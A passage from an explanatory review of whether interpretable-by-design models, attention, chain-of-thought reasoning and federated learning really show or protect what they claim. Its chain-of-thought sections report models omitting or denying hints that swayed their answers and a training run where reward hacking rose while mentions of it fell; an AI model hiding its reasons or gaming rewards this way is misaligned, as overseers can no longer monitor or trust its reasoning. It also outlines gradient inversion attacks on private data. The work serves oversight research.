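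Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for both the length and the direction of the vectors. They define the contribution of token j to the output o at position i as

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

where v is the value vector after the head's final linear step. The cosine is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, and negative if it works against it. A token with a weight of 0.6, a vector one tenth as long as the output and a cosine of 0.5 contributes 0.03. Another with a weight of only 0.1, a vector four times as long as the output and a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.36.

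They tested this measure by removing tokens from the inputs of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If a measure is good, removing the tokens it ranks highest should damage the model's predictions most, and removing those it ranks lowest should damage them least. Raw attention did worst of the four measures, and contribution weights did best. They did not remove the attention sinks, so sinks alone cannot explain raw attention's poor result.

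Changing attention weights directly has given weaker but similar evidence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised models' attention to punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" by 16–24%. Two models showed no effect, one showed mixed effects and one seemed to get slightly worse. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and the two LLaMA models had two runs each. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, shuffled the word vectors and found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured. This is a judgement about appearance, but it is a reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible.

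The best recent case for attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They agree that averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, and propose learning which heads to trust. In one example, a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head concentrated on the three distances in the text, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated passages. The method, AT2, gives each part s of the text the score

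score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to s, and θₗₕ measures how far to rely on that head. To learn the values of θ, they remove random parts of many training texts and measure how much less likely the model's original response becomes. AT2 can then score a new text without removing anything. They report that it does about as well as methods that remove parts of every new text, at a fraction of the cost. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate which regions of an image influence a model's reasoning.

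Attention weights can be good evidence of what influenced an output, but only after someone has checked them against the effects of removing parts of the input. The support then comes from those measurements rather than the model's design, and it applies only to the model that was measured. If a developer later retrained that model with a penalty like the one Pruthi and colleagues used, the old values of θ could be badly wrong, and an auditor would have to repeat the removals to find out.

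## Do models built to be interpretable use the concepts they display?

Attention was part of language models before anyone treated it as an explanation. Some researchers instead build the explanation into the model, so every prediction has to pass through something a person can read. The explanation should be faithful by design, because the model has no other way to reach its answer.

### Predicting through named concepts

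Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model with two parts. The *concept predictor* g takes an input x, such as a knee X-ray, and gives a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The *label predictor* f takes only these scores, ĉ, and predicts the label ŷ, here the severity of arthritis:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A radiologist can read the scores to see why the model predicted severe arthritis. They can also *intervene* by replacing a wrong score with the right value and having f recalculate the label. The structural argument is that f never receives the X-ray, so the concepts must explain the label.

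Developers need training images that people have marked with both the concepts and the label, and can train the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns to predict the labels from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimizing

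label loss + λ × concept loss

where a small λ gives priority to getting the label right.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The joint model's root-mean-square error on the X-rays was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. It mislabelled 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts lowered the error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

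Interventions did not improve the joint model for birds, however, and they slightly increased the error of a joint X-ray model trained with a very small λ. If a label depends only on the concepts, giving the model the true concepts should not increase its error.

### Two species behind one concept

Suppose two bird species both have black wings, and "wing is black" is the only concept on the list. Wing color can't distinguish the species, so a model that used the concept only to represent wing color would have to guess, and would get half the birds right.

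A jointly trained concept predictor can do better by scoring "the wing is black" at 0.71 for the first species and 0.79 for the second. A person reads both scores as meaning the wing is black, but the label predictor can be right every time by predicting the first species when the score is below 0.75 and the second when it is above.

Training rewards this code. When a concept is present, the usual concept loss is −ln(score). Scoring every bird 0.75 gives a loss of 0.2877, while scoring half of them 0.71 and half 0.79 gives an average loss of 0.2891, only 0.0014 higher. But the code can reduce the label loss from 0.69, the loss for guessing between two species, to almost zero.

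Suppose an overseer checks a photograph, sees a black wing and sets the score to 1. The new score is correct, but it erases the code. The label predictor then predicts "second species" for every bird the overseer checks, and its accuracy on them falls from 100% to 50%.

Researchers call this *concept leakage*, meaning that a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the model tells cats from dogs by whether "fur" or "tail" has the slightly higher score. Koh and colleagues were right that the input affects the label only through the scores, but the argument has an inference gap because a score between 0 and 1 can carry much more information than a yes or a no.

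### Tests for leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and comparing them with a label predictor that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the root-mean-square error, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
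|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Label predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and much better than the true value of that concept allowed. Its score for that concept must have carried other information about the severity of the arthritis. The sequential and independent models did close to what the true concept allowed, so Margeloiu and colleagues suspected joint training in particular.

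They also mapped which pixels affected each concept score in the bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even in the independent model. This evidence is weaker because they doubted that the mapping methods suited these models.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed that concept scores can leak extra information about the label even when the model is trained sequentially. The researchers removed all the fours and fives from a dataset of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept was true of any remaining digit, so neither could help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor trained on the two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

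The concept predictor finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so it was not trained to encode information for that task. But its scores reflected how close each image was to looking like a four or a five, which gave some information about which digit it was. Leakage can therefore occur without training that encourages it, if the scores can carry extra detail.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for extra information. In the example of the two species, 0.71 and 0.79 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Accuracy was high with the original scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a large enough set of rounded concepts can still leak information, even if the concepts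 are random and meaningless, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image in some detail.

Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the displayed concepts. One joint model identified 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. This measure is strict because a single wrong concept counts as failure. In Koh and colleagues' joint model with the same λ, each concept was wrong only about 3% of the time on average, which still amounts to a few errors per bird. But an independently trained model got every concept right for 48.1% of the birds, so the joint model had clearly lost some accuracy on the concepts.

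Havasi and colleagues also improved the version with rounded concepts by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. This model got all the concepts right for 81.4% of the birds and the species right for 81.7%, and interventions improved it. For this task, at least, a model could avoid most of the leakage with little loss of accuracy. But the 112 concepts were enough to identify the species, and many tasks have no complete list of concepts like this.

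### Making a score carry only its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for encoding its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

They add the missing penalty. If Zⱼ is the score for concept Cⱼ and X is the input, the aim is to make

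I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The equation says that once we know whether the concept is present, the score reveals nothing more about the image.

The penalty pulls a yes-or-no concept's raw score (before conversion to a probability) towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the two-species example, the probabilities 0.71 and 0.79 correspond to raw scores of about 0.90 and 1.33. The penalty would pull both towards 3, and the noise would blur any small difference that remained.

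Almudévar and colleagues tested the repair by leaving some facts off the concept list, such as the colours of the floor and walls in pictures of simple 3D scenes. They then measured what percentage of the total uncertainty about these facts the scores still removed. The table compares the standard model with the repaired one at the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, repaired | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, repaired |
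|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (3D scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the 3D scenes, the penalty removed the leakage completely, and label accuracy collapsed. The label was the object's shape, and the listed concepts carried little information about it, so the standard model's near-perfect accuracy had come mostly from information not included in the displayed concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult for varied images.

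The repair made interventions more reliable on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset. Correcting many concepts could make the standard model worse but generally improved the repaired model, which performed best with weaker penalties.

### Is some leakage necessary?

The collapse on the 3D scenes supports an argument for leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because experts cannot name everything that matters and labelling every image with each concept is expensive. A model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will choose to use it.

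Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to allow *benign leakage*. The scores, or extra numbers alongside them, should carry any information in the image about the label that the listed concepts leave out, while the information about each listed concept should stay in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, developers add a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone corrects every concept.

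One test used only 22 bird concepts. A model limited to them identified 47.6% of the birds, while a second model that could also freely use 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%. The second model predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the first, and interventions worked better on it. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that the label predictor weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two copies of the limited model trained from different random starting points (4.45).

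This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts in much the same way as one designed not to leak, but the original safety argument still fails. The 26 extra percentage points presumably came mostly from the 500 unnamed numbers, so an overseer could not tell whether the model had identified a bird by its beak or by the branch it sat on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also explains its answers only partly when the list of concepts is incomplete. The paper accepts that leakage may help models learn misleading shortcuts.

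In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that meeting the two conditions does not make corrections safe. A model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as anyone likes, and still become worse by any amount when an overseer corrects its concepts.

Suppose a concept predictor gets wing colour backwards in photographs taken at dusk, and one of the unlabelled numbers flags those photographs. The label predictor can learn to reverse the wing score whenever that number flags a photograph. If an overseer corrects the score, the label predictor reverses the correct value and misidentifies the bird.

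Verghese and colleagues then looked at *partial interventions*, in which an overseer corrects only some of the concepts. This is more realistic, since few people will check every concept on a long list. They trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

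With a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, the share of correction orders containing such a rise fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%. These shares count any rise, however small, so they overstate the danger in this experiment. A hospital that relied on doctors to correct a model would still need to test partial corrections, because good results after a full correction do not guarantee good results after a partial one.

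### Classifying by resemblance

ProtoPNet, a network presented in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), avoids the work of producing a concept list because it needs only the final labels. It compares parts of a new image with *prototypes*, parts of its training images stored as typical of a class. For a photograph of a sparrow, it might display the bird's head beside a stored sparrow's head. Chen and colleagues stress that these comparisons, unlike explanations added afterwards, are actually used to classify the image.

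The network first turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. It measures the distance d between this list and the list for a prototype, then converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. If d² is 0.02, the score is about 3.9, and if d² is 0.3, it is about 1.5. The network keeps the highest score for each prototype, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. It has ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species.

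The structural argument also assumes that two patches with similar numbers look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

Researchers first made the network treat patches that look different to people as similar. They started with a photo of a bird whose head the network had matched to a stored image of a head, then used projected gradient descent to change the pixel values by at most 8/255. People could not see the change, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. It still named the right species, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

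They then got the network to treat patches that look the same to people as different. They saved the training images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left the rest alone, as might happen if a hospital collected scans from two sources. When they gave the trained network a compressed test image and then the uncompressed original, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two images looked nearly identical. Accuracy fell too, so the network had been relying partly on traces of compression. Its display showed a matching bird part but did not reveal this reliance.

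The JPEG result matters more for ordinary use because it did not require an attack on the network. Both experiments rely heavily on selected examples, so they show that the mismatch can occur but not how common it is. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. They found that adversarial training and more varied training images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

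The mismatch is another inference gap, because the network does classify by comparing patches with prototypes but may not compare them in the way the display suggests. Even without an attack, a viewer can't tell from a single stored patch whether the network is comparing colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by displaying several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can look for what they have in common. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the prototypes themselves. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an attack that alters a trained network so that its prototypes become uninformative.

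### Can people use the explanations?

Even a faithful explanation may not help an overseer notice when the model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 people and four explanation methods. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and the related ProtoTree, use prototypes, and the other two highlight regions of the image.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

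Participants still preferred to have explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate. This is bad for safety because the explanations made people more willing to trust the model without making them good at catching its mistakes. It is also a specification gap, because the designers set out to show how the model reaches its answer, but oversight depends on whether people can tell that the answer is wrong.

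*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE was unfair to prototype models because it hid the numerical similarity scores the models use to reach their answers, and because it asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people tend to disagree. The first objection has some merit, since the scores would have shown participants which matches affected the answer most. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because their pilot studies suggested that the full versions would overwhelm participants. A complete ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. Trained specialists might cope with this much information, but HIVE did not test them.

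### Clearer neurons in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model needs, so its designers cannot easily build a bottleneck from named concepts. They can instead try to make each *neuron*, one of the numbers the model computes internally, stand for a single recognizable concept. In ordinary models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). It replaced the function that sets the final value of each neuron in a layer with

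SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of the neurons' initial values. The softmax favours a neuron that is far above the rest. Initial values of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) shrinks to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A feature that occupies one neuron therefore survives almost intact, and one spread over several neurons becomes weaker, which should push the model to give each important feature its own neuron.

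The design partly worked. People examined the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from, and found a clear meaning for about 60% of the neurons in the redesigned model, compared with 35% in an ordinary one. But the design made the model worse at predicting text, so Anthropic had to add a normalization step to restore its performance.

That step can restore features that are spread across neurons. It shifts and rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, so it turns (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for the original (1, 1, 0, 0). Anthropic warned that the design might make some features clearer while hiding others more deeply. Counting clear neurons doesn't measure how much the model relies on the hidden features, so an overseer who read only the clear neurons could miss something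 important.

Researchers now commonly use *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to break a language model's internal numbers into features that people can recognize. Espinosa Zarlenga compares the search for features that respond to a single concept with the second condition for benign leakage, which requires each concept's information to stay in a known place. If the comparison is right, the proof by Verghese and colleagues is also a warning about sparse autoencoders. A developer who has found the feature for one concept still has to test the effect of changing it, because the rest of the model may have learned to compensate for that feature's errors.

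## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step in plain words before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Developers first produced it by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to a question. They now also train *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought. An overseer can read this text far more easily than a list of concept scores, and could check it for a biased assumption or a plan to cheat.

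### Reasoning first, answer second

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the model draws its answer from the probabilities

p(A | P, C)

The structural argument is that the model's written reasoning comes before the answer and is part of the input that produces it, so the reasoning must be what led to the answer.

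A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer. The model still has the whole prompt available when it answers, whereas the part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts the label never receives the image.

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice chemistry question and a remark that a professor favours option B. The model may answer B regardless of its written reasoning. Or the remark may lead the model to write a chemical argument for B, which may then lead it to answer B. In that case the reasoning does cause the answer, but it is biased and omits the remark that prompted it.

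Whether a model's written reasoning is unused or slanted, readers can't reliably infer from it how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the first case as a shortcut from prompt to answer, and requires faithful reasoning to carry the prompt's influence on the answer. Slanted reasoning can meet that requirement and still mislead a reader.

### Cues that the explanations left out

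Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested the argument in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by planting cues in prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

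This shows that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cues that would mislead. Later work found similar failures without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that a leading model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and give reasoning for each. In the paper's own tests of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on prompts from real users, some chains of thought left out important parts of the model's decision.

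### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tasks, and it wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

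In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. The researchers inserted a reasoning step that used 20% instead of 24%. The model evidently used this step, because it calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

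| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
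| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, compared with more than 60% on the algebra task. It made little difference on the science tasks because the model could already answer most of the questions without it. But reasoning can change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it changed many answers.

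Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped in ways a reader could not see. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden information that helped the model.

Getting the same answer after cutting a model's reasoning short does not prove that the explanation is false, since the model could settle on an answer early and then describe its grounds correctly. The tests would also miss slanted reasoning, because cutting a slanted argument short does change the answer. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe what the model was computing, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

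### How often do reasoning models mention a hint?

Planting a hint in a question can reveal written reasoning that is biased, as well as reasoning that has no effect on the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate that a model had disclosed the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hints in a question while using one to answer it.

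Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. The hints for a given question all pointed to the same wrong option, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Models switched in 10,276 cases with the five hints that consisted of added text. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

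The rates also depended on the hint and the judging method. The second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Supposed source of the hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
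| An automated marking system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models were most open about the professor's opinion when measured by the phrase search, but it was the second worst case when Claude judged the reasoning. This is probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but then argues for the same option from chemistry would pass the phrase search and might fail Claude's check.

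Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that had changed its answer, almost twice the earlier figure of 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. No single percentage can therefore describe how faithful a model's reasoning is, but both studies found many omissions. Even in Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 left out about a quarter of the hints that had changed its answer.

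Someone who reads only the final response learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and a model torn between two options might give its real reasons for both but omit the hint that decided between them. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, who may be looking for the very influence that was omitted.

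### When a model cannot do without its reasoning

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that hint experiments test it where the model needs it least, since copying a hinted letter takes no reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx both noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

In one of Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, for example, the model added eight numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then added those to get 492. If a model cannot find the total in one step, a correct answer has to depend on the partial sums, which a reader can check. Lanham and colleagues varied the difficulty by using 2 to 16 numbers, and found that models relied more on their written steps when the sums were harder.

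This defence covers only the steps the model needs to write down. A model that assesses loan applications may have to write down an applicant's income and debts to calculate a ratio, but it can apply a stricter limit to that ratio because of the applicant's postcode without writing down that it did so.

The range of tasks that need written steps shrinks as models improve. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model. Training also matters. Young cites evidence that reasoning models acknowledge hints much more often than other models, and found no strong relationship between size and acknowledgment among the 12 newer models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often continue to write long after they have settled on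 an answer, so a long chain of thought does not prove that a task needed one.

### Letting a program compute the answer

Sometimes a model's answer does not follow from its written reasoning. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model worked through a question about selling toys, arrived at $200 and then answered 0.

Lyu and colleagues prevent this by having separate software compute the answer. The language model translates the question into a short program with comments, and a *solver*, such as the software that runs Python code, executes the program and outputs the answer. In one question, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time, and Rob takes 2 hours. The model wrote a program that calculates 2 × 60 = 120 and then 120 × 2 + 40, and the solver returned 280. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up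 hours and minutes and answered 120.

If S is the solver, the answer is now

A = S(C)

The prompt no longer appears, so by construction it can affect the answer only through the program. This method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 63.3% to 72.3%, but lowered it from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly require factual knowledge.

The language model still writes the program C, with the whole prompt as input. When asked whether an apple would sink in water, the model wrote that apples have a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, and the solver compared the two numbers. If a cue in the prompt had led the model to write 1.2 for the apple, the solver would have answered "yes". The program would show how that number produced the answer, but not why the model wrote it.

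Lyu and colleagues say that they guarantee only the solver's step and that the translation is "still opaque", so their own claim holds. The argument fails if someone takes the design to guarantee that everything behind the answer appears in the program.

Readers without programming experience would rely on the comments, but the solver runs only the code, and in the main experiments nothing ensured that the comments matched the code. A faithful program can also contain false facts. When people checked the programs that had led to correct answers on StrategyQA, they rated only 66.7% as fully correct, although Lyu and colleagues thought some of the low ratings were mistaken. One program gave the correct answer that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but included the false statement that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

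Other designs with solvers share this weakness. *Logic-LM* (2023) limits its guarantee to problems the model has formulated correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect the result, and that translation can lose information needed to solve the problem. One system makes several translations and takes a majority vote. This helps with random errors but would not correct for a cue that biased every translation. Young adds that the approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning, because translating it into symbols is not feasible.

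### Training that taught silence

Training can make written reasoning less faithful without changing when the model writes it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model. Google analysed a training run in which the content of a model's written reasoning directly affected its training, looking for *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended).

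During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less.

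In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change in wording. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the features of a solution are only indirect evidence of a shortcut. But the model wrote its reasoning before its answer throughout the run, so writing the reasoning first does not make it faithful.

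Avoiding such direct pressure may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to that of its original version. The model learned to take shortcuts while its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the task, possibly because the original version would rarely have written about cheating and the penalty therefore discouraged the model from doing so.

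A faithfulness score therefore applies to a model at one stage of its training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that developers could detect a decline by comparing scores from before and after post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. But it found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include results in its safety framework reports. Outside researchers Mayne and colleagues showed that a common test is feasible by evaluating 18 leading models.

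## Does withholding or disguising data keep its information from leaking?

Some designs let through private or hazardous information that their developers meant to block. The developers argue that the information cannot get through because the data containing it never does. The data may stay on the user's device, be disguised before it is sent, be masked with random noise, or be left out of the training set. "Leakage" here means that the information gets through anyway, not the concept leakage found in interpretable models.

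### Sending gradients instead of data

In *federated learning*, users train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to each user's device, which calculates how the weights should change to fit the local data and sends back only the gradient or the weight change. Hospitals, for example, can train a model together without exchanging patient records. Zhu, Liu and Han write in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that people had long believed gradients were safe to share.

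A device can keep its data and send a server only a gradient, but the gradient depends on the data, and sometimes the server can recover the data from it. Suppose a neuron calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from a private record (x₁, x₂). If c is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the gradient is cx₁ and cx₂ for the two weights, and c for b. For the record (3, 5) and c = 0.2, the server receives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 3 and 5. This is an inference gap, because the record stayed on the device, as promised, but the server can still work it out.

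In most networks, this simple division does not work. Zhu and colleagues started instead from a random image x′ and label y′, and adjusted both until their gradient matched the one the user had shared:

min over x′, y′ of ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W(x, y)‖²

Here ∇W is the gradient for the model's weights, and x and y are the private image and its label. The method produced nearly identical copies of images from four collections, including photographs of faces. With pixel values between 0 and 1, its mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. It also recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word.

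Zhu and colleagues tested their attack under favourable conditions, using untrained networks and changing two features of the image network to suit their method. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found that the method had trouble converging and did not consistently find the right labels, but they also showed that an attacker can always work out the label from the gradient in a standard type of classifier. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that a later attack by Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the labels and certain statistics of the private images. Federated learning does not require users to share either.

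### When the server can reconstruct the data

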